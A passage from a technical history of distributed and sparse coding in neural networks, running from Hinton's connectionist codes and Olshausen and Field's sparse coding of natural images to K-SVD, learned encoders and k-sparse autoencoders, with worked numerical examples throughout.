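The later lessons lower the weights from the shared units. This also weakens the network's response to chimpanzees, but repeating all three lessons returns it to 1. Three quarters of that response then comes from the two units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes. In a local code, the response to gorillas would have stayed at zero throughout. The same overlap is harmful when similar items need unrelated responses, and Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that generalization is then just interference.

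A distributed code can also represent new concepts without additional units, whereas a local code needs a spare unit with suitable connections for each one. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others, the chance that at least one unit connects to all six units in a given set is one in a million.

Coarse coding represents a continuous quantity, such as position, with units that respond to overlapping ranges of values. Suppose 100 units each respond to a dot within their own circular zone, and the zones lie at random on a square with sides of 1. The set of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone. If the zones have a radius of 0.05, a dot that moves straight across the square passes through about ten of them and crosses about 20 edges. With a radius of 0.1, it crosses about 40, so the less specific units locate the dot more precisely.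 For n units with zones of radius r in a space of k dimensions, accuracy is proportional to n × r^(k−1), so doubling the radius in six dimensions improves accuracy 32-fold.

This works only if few features are present at once. When several dots fall in one zone, the unit cannot distinguish them, so as a rule of thumb a zone should be about as wide as the spacing between neighbouring dots. Nearby dots also activate similar sets of units and so have similar effects on the rest of the network, whether or not that is useful.

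The link between a word's spelling and its meaning is nearly arbitrary, so it seems to call for one unit per word. Hinton and colleagues showed that shared units can work here too. Let each intermediate unit respond to w words and each word activate u such units. An element of meaning turns on only if every active unit supports it. If a fraction p of all words have that element, it turns on by mistake with probability

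(1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u.

With w = 20 and u = 10, the network needs half as many intermediate units as words. The distributed code is reliable because the meanings are sparse. Mistakes occur about 2.5 times in 100 million if p is 1%, but 86% of the time if p is 20%.

They also trained a network with 20 intermediate units on 20 words. When they removed one unit, the network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, spread over several words, and in 83 of these errors it produced the exact meaning of another word. In a local code, removing one unit would have eliminated one word completely. The experiment is evidence that a distributed code tolerates damage, but not that it needs fewer units, since a local code would also have needed 20.

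Hinton and colleagues granted that local units make it easier for a network's designer to know what the parts stand for, but they warned that this understanding is often illusory if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interactions.

### Between local and distributed

Klindt and colleagues cite two sources for the distinction between local and distributed codes, the connectionists' 1986 work and *Local vs. Distributed Coding*, a 1989 article by the vision researcher Simon Thorpe. Four colours and four shapes, for example, give 16 combinations. A fully local code uses 16 units, one for each combination. Another code uses eight units, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a red square activates two of them. A third uses four units and gives each combination its own arbitrary on-off pattern.

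The eight-unit and four-unit codes are both distributed, but they differ in what an observer can learn from a single unit. In the eight-unit code, every unit has an obvious name, although none stands for a whole object. In the four-unit code, a unit may be on for a red square, a green circle and six other combinations that have nothing in common. Barlow's cardinal cells resemble the eight-unit code. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, objected that the terms "local" and "distributed" describe neural codes poorly and called for a better classification.

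### The superposition catastrophe

Suppose the network with eight units is shown a red square and a green circle. The units for red, green, square and circle all turn on. A red circle and a green square would turn on the same four units, so the activity doesn't show which colour belongs to which shape. Von der Malsburg named this the superposition catastrophe. The general problem of working out which parts belong together is called the binding problem. Hinton and colleagues encountered it with dots on a plane. If one group of units represents horizontal position and another represents vertical position, two dots turn on two units in each group, and the activity doesn't show which horizontal position goes with which vertical position.

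Making the units for individual properties more selective would not help, because all eight are already perfectly selective. The difficulty therefore affects both Barlow's small combinations of cells and the connectionists' patterns.

A sparse code can avoid the problem if each whole combination has its own unit or its own sparse pattern, because two sparse patterns active together rarely resemble a third. But giving each combination its own unit takes many units. Ten values each of colour, shape, size and position need 40 units if each value has one, but 10,000 if each combination does. In his *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton asks whether the brain sets aside a neuron for a big, yellow Volkswagen in advance or creates one on the fly. Random sparse patterns need fewer units but, as with the cherry and the apple, they prevent generalization. Sparse codes can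 also increase the number of memories that some networks store, an advantage that Rolls and Treves (1990) examined in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*. How far this holds depends on the kind of unit and the learning rule.

Von der Malsburg himself proposed using the timing of firing to show which features belong together. The units for red and square could fire together, and those for green and circle a few milliseconds later. In 1986, von der Malsburg and Werner Schneider simulated a network that used synchronized firing to separate sounds heard at the same time. Such a code uses the same eight units, but only a few groups can take turns before their firing overlaps, and the units that read it must detect coincidences. Most artificial networks pass only a single vector of activations from layer to layer, which cannot represent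 this timing. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism and the Brain* (2023), von der Malsburg still maintained that nobody had satisfactorily explained how mental patterns correspond to physical states of the brain.

Roles offer a third solution. To represent "chimpanzees like onions", Hinton and colleagues used one group of units for the one who likes and another for the thing liked. Each group could hold the pattern for any item. They also suggested combining each item with its role into a new pattern, then adding these patterns to represent the whole. Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) gave this idea a general mathematical form, in which each unit computes the product of one element of the item's vector and one element of the role's vector.

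Let square be (1, 2), circle (3, 1), red (1, 1) and green (1, −1), with the colours serving as roles. Multiplying every element of a shape by every element of its colour gives a grid of four numbers:

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Green circle | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Sum of the two | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| Sum for red circle and green square | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

The two scenes now have different sums. To find out which shape is red, we multiply each row of the first sum by the vector for red, (1, 1), add up the products in each row and divide by 2, the vector's squared length. This gives (1, 2), the square. Recovery is exact because the vectors for red and green are at right angles. If each role vector instead has a single 1 in its own position and 0s elsewhere, the method reduces to a separate group of units for each role.

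Tensor products let both items and roles be distributed, but they need many units. Items of 100 dimensions and roles of 10 dimensions require 1,000 units, and using the result as an item in a larger structure requires 10,000. Smolensky also formally defined superposition as representing "A and B" by the sum of their vectors. The word's later use, for a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions, also involves adding vectors.

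### Backpropagation and hidden units

None of these schemes explains where suitable patterns come from. Hinton and colleagues give the example of four strings, wig, leg, weg and lig, of which only the first two are words. A string is a word if it contains both w and i or neither. No set of weights on the individual letters can separate the words from the nonwords, just as no single unit can detect when exactly one of two others is on. The network needs middle units that respond to combinations of letters, such as w with i.

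Competition does not reliably produce useful middle, or hidden, units. A cluster of two units would probably divide the strings by the letter in one position, as Rumelhart and Zipser's did, and this would not separate words from non-words. A cluster of four could give each string its own unit, but that is a local code. Backpropagation adjusts weights to reduce the output error. If the output for wig is too low and a hidden unit has a positive weight to the output unit, backpropagation changes the hidden unit's incoming weights so that it responds more strongly to wig. The task thus determines what the hidden units detect.

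Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, applied this to two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "mother", and was trained to output the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated who resembled whom. The next layer had only six units for the person. Some of these units learned to represent nationality, generation or branch of the family, because these properties helped to predict the answers.

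The two volumes that Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) edited with their research group covered both competitive learning and backpropagation. But when Hinton and colleagues discussed which combinations a network needs, they referred readers to the chapters on backpropagation and on Boltzmann machines, networks of units that switch on and off at random. Once errors at the output could train the middle layers, researchers with a task and labeled examples no longer needed competitive learning. Researchers who modelled the brain or looked for structure in unlabeled data continued to study self-organization.

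The six units in the family network were partly readable, but backpropagation does not require readable units. For example, one hidden unit might represent nationality with activation a and another might represent generation with activation b. If units can have negative activations, another network could use a + b and a − b instead, and its next layer could recover a as half of their sum. Both networks would give the same answers, but neither unit in the second would represent nationality or generation alone.

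## Sparse coding of natural images, 1987–2008

Backpropagation favors neither units that represent a and b nor units that represent a + b and a − b. Favoring representations with few active units can settle the choice. Suppose a and b are each usually zero. When a is 1 and b is 0, the network with separate units has one active unit, but the other has two, because a + b and a − b both equal 1. In the competitive networks of the 1970s and 1980s, sparse activity was a by-product of strong units silencing weaker ones. Between 1987 and 1996, vision researchers made it an objective in its own right. They found that a network trained on photographs with this objective develops units much like cells in the visual cortex.

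### The statistics of natural images

Some of the orientation-selective cells that Hubel and Wiesel discovered are "simple cells", which have three properties. They are localized, so each responds only to a small area of the image. They are oriented, so each prefers edges or bars at one angle. They are also band-pass, so each responds to detail of a limited range of widths, typically one to two octaves (an octave is a doubling). A Gabor function, a short run of light and dark stripes that fades out on all sides, has all three properties.

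In 1987 the vision researcher David Field asked how well such cells suit the images that animals see. According to Foldiak and Endres, he found that functions limited in both position and stripe width, such as Gabor functions, give the sparsest responses to natural images.

For example, suppose a row of eight pixels has brightness values 5, 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9, 9. If each of seven units subtracts one pixel from the next, their outputs are 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0. Photographs contain many smooth regions separated by edges, so most differences between neighboring pixels are close to zero and a few are large. Földiák describes this pattern in later work by Field, in which a different small subset of filters responded strongly to each image.

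Field measured such sparseness by kurtosis, the average fourth power of a unit's deviations from its mean, divided by the square of its variance, minus 3. A unit whose outputs follow a bell curve scores 0. A unit that is silent 95% of the time and otherwise outputs 1 or −1 equally often scores 17, but would score −2 if it were never silent.

Earlier attempts to learn such filters from images mostly used linear units and Hebbian learning. These methods find principal components, which are perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, show that the principal components of small image patches extend across the whole patch and mostly look nothing like simple cells. This is because principal components depend only on correlations between pairs of pixels. Suppose three pixels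 take the values 000, 011, 101 and 110 equally often. Any two pixels are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

Correlations between pairs of pixels do not fully capture edges. Olshausen and Field took an image of squiggly lines, measured how every pair of pixels up to eight pixels apart varied together, and generated a new image with similar pairwise statistics. The new image contained no lines. When they instead matched the statistics of whole 3-by-3 blocks, short oriented segments reappeared. To discover edges, a learning rule therefore needs to be sensitive to relationships among more than two pixels.

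### Földiák's network

According to *Asynchronous Hebbian/anti-Hebbian networks* (2025), Földiák objected that codes formed by competition have limited capacity and generalize poorly. His 1990 network let several units be active together, and he tested it on images made of horizontal and vertical lines. In the usual version of this task, such as the *Bar Learning problem* for the neural simulator ANNarchy, the grid has 8 by 8 pixels and each line appears with a probability of 1/8. There are 16 possible lines, so an image contains two on average. Sixteen units are enough if each detects one line, whereas a network that allows only one active unit would need a separate unit for nearly every one of the 65,536 possible combinations.

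The network had three learning rules. Let y be 1 for an active unit and 0 for a silent one, and let p be the share of inputs for which each unit should be active. The small constants α, β and γ set the speed of learning.

- The Hebbian rule changes the weight q from input x to a unit by βy(x − q). Only active units learn, and their weights approach the average of the inputs that activate them.
- The anti-Hebbian rule changes the inhibition between units i and j by α(yᵢyⱼ − p²). Inhibition grows if the two are active together more often than independent units would be, and otherwise shrinks, though never below zero.
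- The threshold rule, which does the same job as Rumelhart and Zipser's adjustable thresholds, changes a unit's threshold by γ(y − p).

Suppose p = 1/8 and two units both detect the top line. They are active together for 1/8 of the images, eight times the target of 1/64, so inhibition between them grows until one usually silences the other. The silenced unit's threshold then falls until it responds to something else. Once each unit detects a different line, every unit is active 1/8 of the time and every pair 1/64 of the time, so thresholds and inhibition stop changing on average. A unit's weights are then 1 from the pixels on its line and about 0.23 from the other pixels, because other lines cover each of those in 15 of 64 images.

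Földiák's units learned the individual lines, and *Asynchronous Hebbian/anti-Hebbian networks* reproduced the result. But the outcome depends on the settings. In the related model of *Unsupervised learning by a nonlinear network with Hebbian excitatory and anti-Hebbian inhibitory neurons* (2018), adjusting the competition between connections made the learned features look more like parts or more like wholes. The designer of Földiák's network also chose p, and no rule measured how accurately the active units described the input.

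### One cost for accuracy and sparseness

Bruno Olshausen and Field, then at Cornell University, put both requirements into one formula. Their model describes an image patch as a weighted sum of atoms:

x = Φa + noise.

Here x is the list of pixel values, each column of Φ is an atom, and a is the list of weights, or coefficients. In its now standard form, the cost of a description is

½‖x − Φa‖² + λΣ|aᵢ|.

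The first term is half the sum of the squared reconstruction errors. The second adds up the sizes of the coefficients, and λ determines the trade-off between accuracy and sparseness. Without the first term, setting every coefficient to zero would minimize the objective.

*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, *Nature*, 1996) omits the ½, a change that only rescales λ. Its main experiment also replaces |a| with log(1 + a²), after scaling the coefficients, but the two gave qualitatively similar results.

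The choice of penalty matters more than it may seem. The earlier example of the vector (3, 4) and the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) shows why, once a third exact description is included:

| Coefficients | Active atoms | Sum of sizes | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 0 | 2 | 7 | 25 |
| 0, 0, 5 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 3 | 6 | 12.5 |

Penalizing the sizes of the coefficients favours the description with one atom, whereas penalizing their squares favours the one that uses all three, because one large coefficient then adds more to the penalty than several moderate ones.

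George Harpur, who was working on a similar model, pointed out to Olshausen and Field that the cost can also be interpreted in terms of probability. If the noise is Gaussian, minimizing the cost finds the most probable coefficients for an image, given a prior assumption about their distribution. The penalty |a| corresponds to an exponential distribution and log(1 + a²) to a Cauchy distribution. Both peak at zero and have heavy tails, so using either one amounts to assuming that most atoms are absent from most images.

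Learning alternates between two steps. The inference step keeps the atoms fixed and adjusts the coefficients until the cost for the current patch stops falling. The dictionary update keeps the coefficients fixed and applies Hebbian learning to the remaining error, moving each atom by a small constant times its coefficient times that error, averaged over many patches.

Suppose the only active atom is (0.6, 0.8) and the patch is (4, 3). If we ignore the penalty, the best coefficient is 4.8, which gives a reconstruction of (2.88, 3.84) and an error of (1.12, −0.84). With a learning constant of 0.01, the atom becomes about (0.65, 0.76), which is closer to the direction of the patch.

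If the atoms could have any length, the procedure could reduce the penalty without finding a better code. Doubling the length of every atom and halving every coefficient halves Σ|a| but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Olshausen and Field therefore adjusted the lengths of the atoms to keep the variance of every coefficient equal. Other versions fix the length of each atom at 1.

### What the model learned from photographs

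Olshausen and Field trained on ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. Coarse variations in brightness account for most of the variance in such pictures, so minimizing the squared error would mostly mean reproducing those variations. They therefore filtered the images to give finer detail more weight, and removed the finest detail to avoid artefacts of the pixel grid. They trained 192 randomly initialized atoms on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The atoms stabilized after about 400,000 patches.

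Nearly all the atoms came to resemble short edges or bars, each with its own position, angle and scale, although those for the coarsest patterns were more spread out. Their bandwidth averaged 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and their length averaged 1.3 times their width, compared with about 2 for simple cells. Together they covered the full range of positions, angles and scales. Previous learning algorithms had not produced a complete set with all three properties of simple cells.

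Olshausen and Field also trained the model on artificial images made from known components. They used single pixels in one test, gratings that filled the patch in another, and overlapping Gabor functions in a third. The model recovered the components each time. This shows that the edges it learned from photographs came from the photographs and not from the objective alone.

The sparseness of the coefficients is weaker evidence that the atoms fit the data. Their kurtosis was 20 with trained atoms, but it was 7.0 even with random ones, because inference favors a sparse description whatever the dictionary. The trained dictionary was better because it allowed sparser coefficients at the same λ. The average entropy of a coefficient, a measure of how unpredictable it is, fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the images' variance.

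Olshausen, in *Sparse coding simulation software*, released the program and training images, so others could repeat and modify the experiment.

### Why the causes of an image might be sparse

Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images have sparse structure, because contrast in these images is concentrated in compact places such as edges. Foldiak and Endres gave a more general reason to expect sparseness. An image may have millions of pixels but far fewer causes, such as the objects in the scene and their positions. Most objects in the world are absent from any particular scene, so a description of the image by its causes would be sparse. In their view, sparseness is a heuristic for finding the causes, not the ultimate goal. A code that represents a tiger separately from the colour of the leaves is useful because an animal should flee only in response to the tiger.

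The other argument is that sparseness can make a code's coefficients more statistically independent. If the code preserves all the information in an image, the entropies of its coefficients add up to at least the entropy of the image, and any excess measures how much the coefficients depend on each other. Lowering the individual entropies therefore reduces the dependence, and one way to lower them is to give each coefficient a distribution with a sharp peak at zero.

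In Barlow's example, the separate entropies of fibres A and B add up to 1.26 bits at the frequencies given earlier, but together the fibres carry only 0.96 bits. After recoding, the separate entropies of X and Y also add up to 0.96 bits, so the recoded fibres are almost exactly independent.

Causes in the world are often related. Leaves tend to occur with branches, for example, and an edge tends to continue into the next patch. Foldiak and Endres describe near-independence as necessary but not sufficient for a code whose parts are separately useful. A sparse code may therefore combine causes that usually occur together, or divide one cause among several atoms, and still have a low loss. Olshausen and Field's atoms are edges and bars, which are much simpler than objects.

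### Why inference becomes hard

If the atoms all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, inference is easy because no atom's coefficient affects another's. Each atom's best coefficient is its dot product with the input (the sum of the products of their corresponding elements), apart from a small correction for the penalty.

An overcomplete dictionary has more atoms than the input has dimensions, so the atoms can't all be at right angles, and the same input has infinitely many exact descriptions. Olshausen and Field still had reason to want one, because a larger dictionary can match each structure in the image more closely and the brain seems to have room for it. According to Földiák, the primary visual cortex has about a hundred times as many neurons as there are optic nerve fibres indirectly supplying it. The 1996 experiment used fewer atoms than pixels, though the filtering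 had reduced the number of meaningful dimensions. Olshausen and Field examined the overcomplete case in more detail in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997).

Inference is difficult because it requires selecting which atoms to use, and there are about 1.5 × 10^16 ways to choose 10 atoms out of 192, too many to try. The penalty |a| makes the problem manageable because every local minimum of the objective is then a global minimum, so a procedure that keeps descending will reach the lowest value. The penalty log(1 + a²) does not guarantee this. With either penalty, inference takes many steps for each image, and the right coefficient for one atom depends on the coefficients of the others.

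This dependence is called explaining away. A wet lawn is evidence of rain, but much weaker evidence once one knows that a sprinkler was on. Similarly, an atom may match an input only because it resembles another atom that already accounts for that input.

### Lateral inhibition from the cost

For two atoms of length 1, multiplying out the error term gives

½‖x‖² − b₁a₁ − b₂a₂ + ½a₁² + ½a₂² + Ga₁a₂,

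where b₁ and b₂ are the matches between the input and each atom, and G is the overlap between the atoms, calculated in the same way. The last term makes it expensive for overlapping atoms to be active together. If coefficients cannot be negative, adding the penalty and finding the lowest cost for a₁ gives

a₁ = max(0, b₁ − Ga₂ − λ).

Atom 1 receives excitation b₁ from the input and inhibition Ga₂ from atom 2, and its threshold is λ. This lateral inhibition follows from the requirement to reconstruct the input accurately, not from the sparseness penalty, and did not have to be added separately. In the cognitron, inhibition depended on how close two cells were in the sheet, whereas here it depends on how similar their atoms are, so atoms at right angles do not inhibit each other.

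Olshausen and Field's equations already contained this recurrent term. In 2008 Christopher Rozell and colleagues, including Olshausen, turned it into a simpler network, the locally competitive algorithm. Each unit's internal state u moves toward the excitation it receives minus the inhibition it receives. Its output is max(0, u − λ) if coefficients cannot be negative. A unit whose state is below the threshold λ outputs exactly zero and inhibits no other unit.

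Suppose two atoms have an overlap of 0.6, the input is exactly atom 1, and λ is 0.1. The matches are 1 for atom 1 and 0.6 for atom 2. A single-pass encoder that subtracts the threshold λ from each match returns 0.9 and 0.5, so atom 2 gets a substantial coefficient even though the input contains none of it.

In the competitive network, let both internal states start at zero and move halfway to their targets at each step. The outputs are then:

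| Step | Atom 1 | Atom 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Settled | 0.90 | 0 |

At the end, atom 2 receives an excitation of 0.6 and an inhibition of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which leaves 0.06, below the threshold. The value of the objective function is 0.095, compared with 0.24 for the single-pass answer. The output for atom 1 is 0.9 rather than 1 because the penalty shrinks every active coefficient.

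A higher threshold would not solve the problem for the single-pass encoder. It would have to be at least 0.6 to silence atom 2, and the encoder would then miss an input consisting of atom 2 at half strength. The competitive network can also use both atoms when both are needed. If the input is the sum of the two, each has a match of 1.6. The single pass returns 1.5 for both, which is far too high, while the competitive network settles at about 0.94 for both. A network in which only one unit can win would represent only one of the two atoms.

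Competition makes a unit more selective than its atom alone would. In the example, atom 2 resembles the input, but its unit stays inactive. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* proposed that such effects could explain why real simple cells depart slightly from linear behaviour. There was already a sign of this in the 1996 results, where Olshausen and Field mapped each unit's responses with small spots of light. The responsive areas looked very similar to the atoms but were somewhat smaller.

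### Matching pursuit and independent component analysis

Matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced in 1993, finds a sparse description without settling. It chooses the atom that best matches the input, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. In the example with two atoms, it chooses atom 1 with a coefficient of 1, which leaves nothing to describe.

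Matching pursuit is fast, but it never revises its choices. Given the input (3, 3) and the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), it starts with the third atom because that atom has the largest inner product with the input, 4.2. This leaves a remainder of (0.48, −0.36), which takes both of the other atoms to remove. The result uses all three atoms, although the first two, each multiplied by 3, would have reproduced the input exactly. The method is also only for inference, so the dictionary must be supplied separately.

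Independent component analysis learns a dictionary by searching for a linear transformation of the input that makes the outputs as statistically independent as possible. Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski applied it to natural scenes and reported in 1997 that the independent components are edge filters. Foldiak and Endres note that the method is formally equivalent to sparse coding under certain conditions. This is true, for example, when there is no noise and there are as many atoms as dimensions.

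Inference then takes only one pass. Suppose atom 1 is (1, 0) and atom 2 is (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is 0.6. A unit for atom 2 with weights (0, 1.25) responds with 1 to atom 2 and 0 to atom 1, because its weights are at right angles to atom 1. Adding a third atom along another line makes this impossible, because no direction in a plane is at right angles to two atoms that lie along different lines. An overcomplete dictionary therefore needs competition or some other nonlinear step.

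Olshausen and Field thought the similar results from other methods supported sparse coding as an explanation of simple cells. The agreement suggests that the edges are a real property of natural images and not an accident of one algorithm. But because methods with different objectives gave similar results, the shape of the cells' receptive fields cannot show which of these objectives the brain optimizes, if any.

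### Evidence from the visual cortex

A more direct test is to measure how sparse the activity of real cells is. This is difficult because recordings include only a few cells, and the choice of cells can bias the result. Földiák points out that a cell responding to only one object looks inactive during nearly every test. Researchers who fail to find its preferred stimulus usually move on to another cell, so the most selective cells may be missing from the data.

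In an influential experiment published in 2000, William Vinje and Jack Gallant recorded from cells in the primary visual cortex of awake macaques that were either looking freely at natural scenes or watching images that simulated natural viewing. Some stimuli covered only a cell's classical receptive field, the area in which it responds directly, while others also covered the area around it. The larger stimuli made individual cells more selective, activity across the population sparser, and the responses of pairs of cells much less correlated. Explaining away would have roughly this effect, because when the stimulus includes the surroundings, other cells can account for the same structure.

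Experience can also make neural responses sparser. In *Passive Exposure Sparsifies Neural Activity in the Primary Visual Cortex*, animals saw the same set of images over several days. Cells with low or moderate activity came to respond less, while the responses of highly active cells stayed similar.

High sparseness alone does not show that the cortex maximizes it, because any population of selective cells will be fairly sparse, as Olshausen and Field's random atoms were. In *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (2009), Berkes, White and Fiser therefore tested how sparseness changes. They trained a sparse coding model on natural images and used it to make two predictions. Sparseness should increase with visual experience, as it did while the model learned. Weakening the connections between cells should decrease sparseness, because competition then fails and several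 cells respond to the same structure.

One of their measures compares the square of the average firing rate with the average of the squared rates, on a scale from 0 to 1. Four cells with rates of 4, 0, 0 and 0 score 1, cells with rates of 2, 2, 0 and 0 score 0.67, and four equally active cells score 0. They applied this measure across cells at one moment and to each cell over time. They also measured the share of cells whose activity was below a threshold.

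For the first prediction, they showed film scenes to 15 ferrets aged from about 29 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days. Each ferret had 16 electrodes in the primary visual cortex and watched for 25 minutes in total. All three measures of sparseness fell with age, with correlations between −0.65 and −0.79. Dependence between the activity of different cells rose with age, with a correlation of 0.73.

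The second experiment recorded 39 units in total from three adult rats. The rats watched a film of a walk through the woods while awake and under four levels of isoflurane, an anaesthetic. Berkes and colleagues cite evidence that low concentrations of isoflurane disrupt connections within the cortex but leave visual input mostly intact. In their own recordings, the response to a flashing stimulus did not weaken significantly relative to background activity. All three measures of sparseness still rose as anaesthesia deepened, so the code was least sparse when the rats were awake.

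These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the cortex simply makes its activity as sparse as possible, but neither experiment is decisive. The electrodes often picked up several cells at once, which lowers the measured sparseness. Berkes and colleagues argue that this does not affect comparisons between conditions. The prediction about development also depends on the network's initial activity. In Földiák's network, units that are active less often than the target p lower their thresholds, so a network that begins with too little activity becomes less sparse as it learns.

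Anaesthesia complicates the comparison in rats because it reduces firing in general. Adding a background rate of 1 to cells with rates of 4, 0, 0 and 0 lowers their score from 1 to 0.57, so removing background activity can raise the score without any change in how cells compete. Berkes and colleagues considered this sensitivity appropriate because arguments for sparse coding are partly about the energy that firing uses. Uniform shifts in rate do not affect their threshold measure, which showed the same trend.

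They suggested that visual cells may combine input from the eye with signals from neighbouring cells and higher areas, which would help to interpret ambiguous edges using the whole scene. Cells would then become more dependent on each other with experience and be more active in the awake animal. They still considered efficient coding plausible for the retina, which has to send its signals through the bottleneck of the optic nerve.

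## Sparse learning as an engineering method, and why it lost ground, 2006–2016

Engineers had a reason to try sparse coding whether or not the cortex uses it. In the mid-2000s, most image-recognition systems relied on hand-designed features, and labeled images were scarce. Sparse coding could learn features from unlabeled images, but it was slow, because both learning the dictionary of features and describing each new image required a long optimization.

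### K-SVD

*K-SVD* (Aharon et al., 2006) sped up dictionary learning by extending k-means, a standard method for sorting data into K groups. K-means assigns each input to the nearest of K vectors, moves each vector to the average of the inputs assigned to it, and repeats. This is an extreme sparse code in which each input uses one atom with a coefficient of 1. K-SVD lets each input use a few atoms with any coefficients.

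Each round begins by choosing atoms for every input, usually with a refined form of matching pursuit. K-SVD then updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it takes only the inputs that use it, subtracts what the other atoms contribute, and finds the direction that best fits the remainders. If the remainders are (2, 1) and (4, 2), the new atom is (0.89, 0.45) and its coefficients are 2.24 and 4.47. Olshausen and Field had held the coefficients fixed while they changed the atoms. K-SVD changes both together, which makes learning converge faster.

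Dead units reappeared here as atoms that few inputs used. Aharon and colleagues replaced each of these atoms with the input that the dictionary represented worst. When two atoms were nearly identical, they replaced one of them in the same way. They justified the replacement by assuming that all atoms are equally important, much as DeSieno had wanted every unit to win equally often.

### Replacing the optimization with an encoder

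K-SVD still had to search for the right atoms for every new input. Yann LeCun's group at New York University trained a network to predict the result of the search. Researchers now call this amortized inference, because the cost of optimization falls mostly on training. The encoder of Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, multiplies the input by a weight matrix, adds biases, passes each total through an S-shaped function and rescales it. If F(x) is its output, the cost is

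‖x − Φa‖² + λΣ|aᵢ| + α‖a − F(x)‖².

The first two terms are the sparse coding objective, up to a rescaling of λ, and the third penalizes codes that differ from the encoder's prediction. For each training patch, the method starts from that prediction, adjusts the code a to lower the full objective, and then updates the dictionary and the encoder by a small step to fit that code better.

When the constant α is zero, the encoder has no influence on the dictionary, and the method is close to Olshausen and Field's. As α grows without limit, the code has to equal the encoder's output, and the model becomes a sparse autoencoder. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues found that this limiting case worked well when the code was about as large as the input, but that an intermediate α gave better features when the code was highly overcomplete. The sparse autoencoders that researchers later trained on language models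 use the limiting case, and their codes are usually highly overcomplete.

The encoder was more than 100 times faster than an exact algorithm, and over 800 times faster at the sparsity that gave the best recognition. It approximated the exact codes only roughly, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.1 decibels on natural image patches, so the error had about half the variance of the codes themselves. It also never produced exact zeros. Yet a classifier recognized objects slightly better with the encoder's codes than with exact ones, and the encoder's codes were more stable from one video frame to the next.

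In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, Gregor and LeCun (2010) identified a deeper limitation of single-pass encoders. Each unit's output depends only on the input, not on the other units, so the encoder cannot explain away the second of two overlapping atoms, as in the earlier example.

Their solution was to build a few rounds of competition into the encoder. It repeats the update

a ← h(Wx + Sa),

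where h moves every value toward zero by a threshold and sets small values to exactly zero. The matrix S carries the inhibition between units. In ordinary sparse coding, the dictionary determines W and S, and the update may need dozens of repetitions. Gregor and LeCun fixed the number of repetitions in advance and used backpropagation to find the W, S and thresholds that best reproduced the exact codes. They tested this on image patches of 10 by 10 pixels:

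| Method | Error in the code, 100 atoms | Error in the code, 400 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass, S-shaped function | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| Single pass, threshold function | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| Learned competition, 1 round | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| Learned competition, 7 rounds | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| Standard fast algorithm, 1 round | 21 | 22 |

The standard algorithm needed 18 rounds to match one round of the learned version with 100 atoms, and 35 rounds with 400. The learned version can use fewer rounds because it only has to work on inputs like its training data. Gregor and LeCun warned that running it for more rounds than it was trained for might not bring its output closer to the exact code.

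The remaining errors had little effect on recognition. With a related encoder that updates one coefficient at a time, a classifier misread 1.66% of handwritten digits after a single pass and 1.42% after ten updates, which took about twice as long. Exact inference lowered the error to 1.33% but took 37 times as long as the single pass. Gregor and LeCun considered the difference between 1.42% and 1.33% insignificant.

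### Two sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. Backpropagation trains the encoder and decoder together, with no separate inference step. If the hidden layer is large, the network could just copy the input, so it needs a constraint to learn anything useful.

Andrew Ng of Stanford taught a popular version. Ng (2011), in *Sparse autoencoder*, his course notes, complained that researchers were spending years designing features by hand. His rule constrains each hidden unit's average activation q over the training data, pushing it toward a small target p. *Comparison of Training Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) gives the penalty for one unit as

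p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If the target for a unit's average activation is 0.05, the penalty is 0 for a unit that meets it, about 0.09 for a unit that averages 0.2, and about 0.04 for one that averages 0.01. The penalty grows without limit as the average approaches zero, so it discourages dead units as well as overactive ones. Földiák's self-adjusting thresholds had the same purpose.

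The rule controls only lifetime sparseness, so it does not guarantee a sparse code for any one input. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, raised this objection and proposed to control the number of active units directly. Their encoder computes

z = Wᵀx + b,

keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. The decoder rebuilds the input as Wz + b′, and backpropagation changes the weights of only the k chosen units. If four units have totals of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 and k is 2, the code is 0.9, 0, 0.7, 0. There is no sparsity penalty and no other nonlinearity. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) later adopted this rule for language models and cited Makhzani and Frey as its source.

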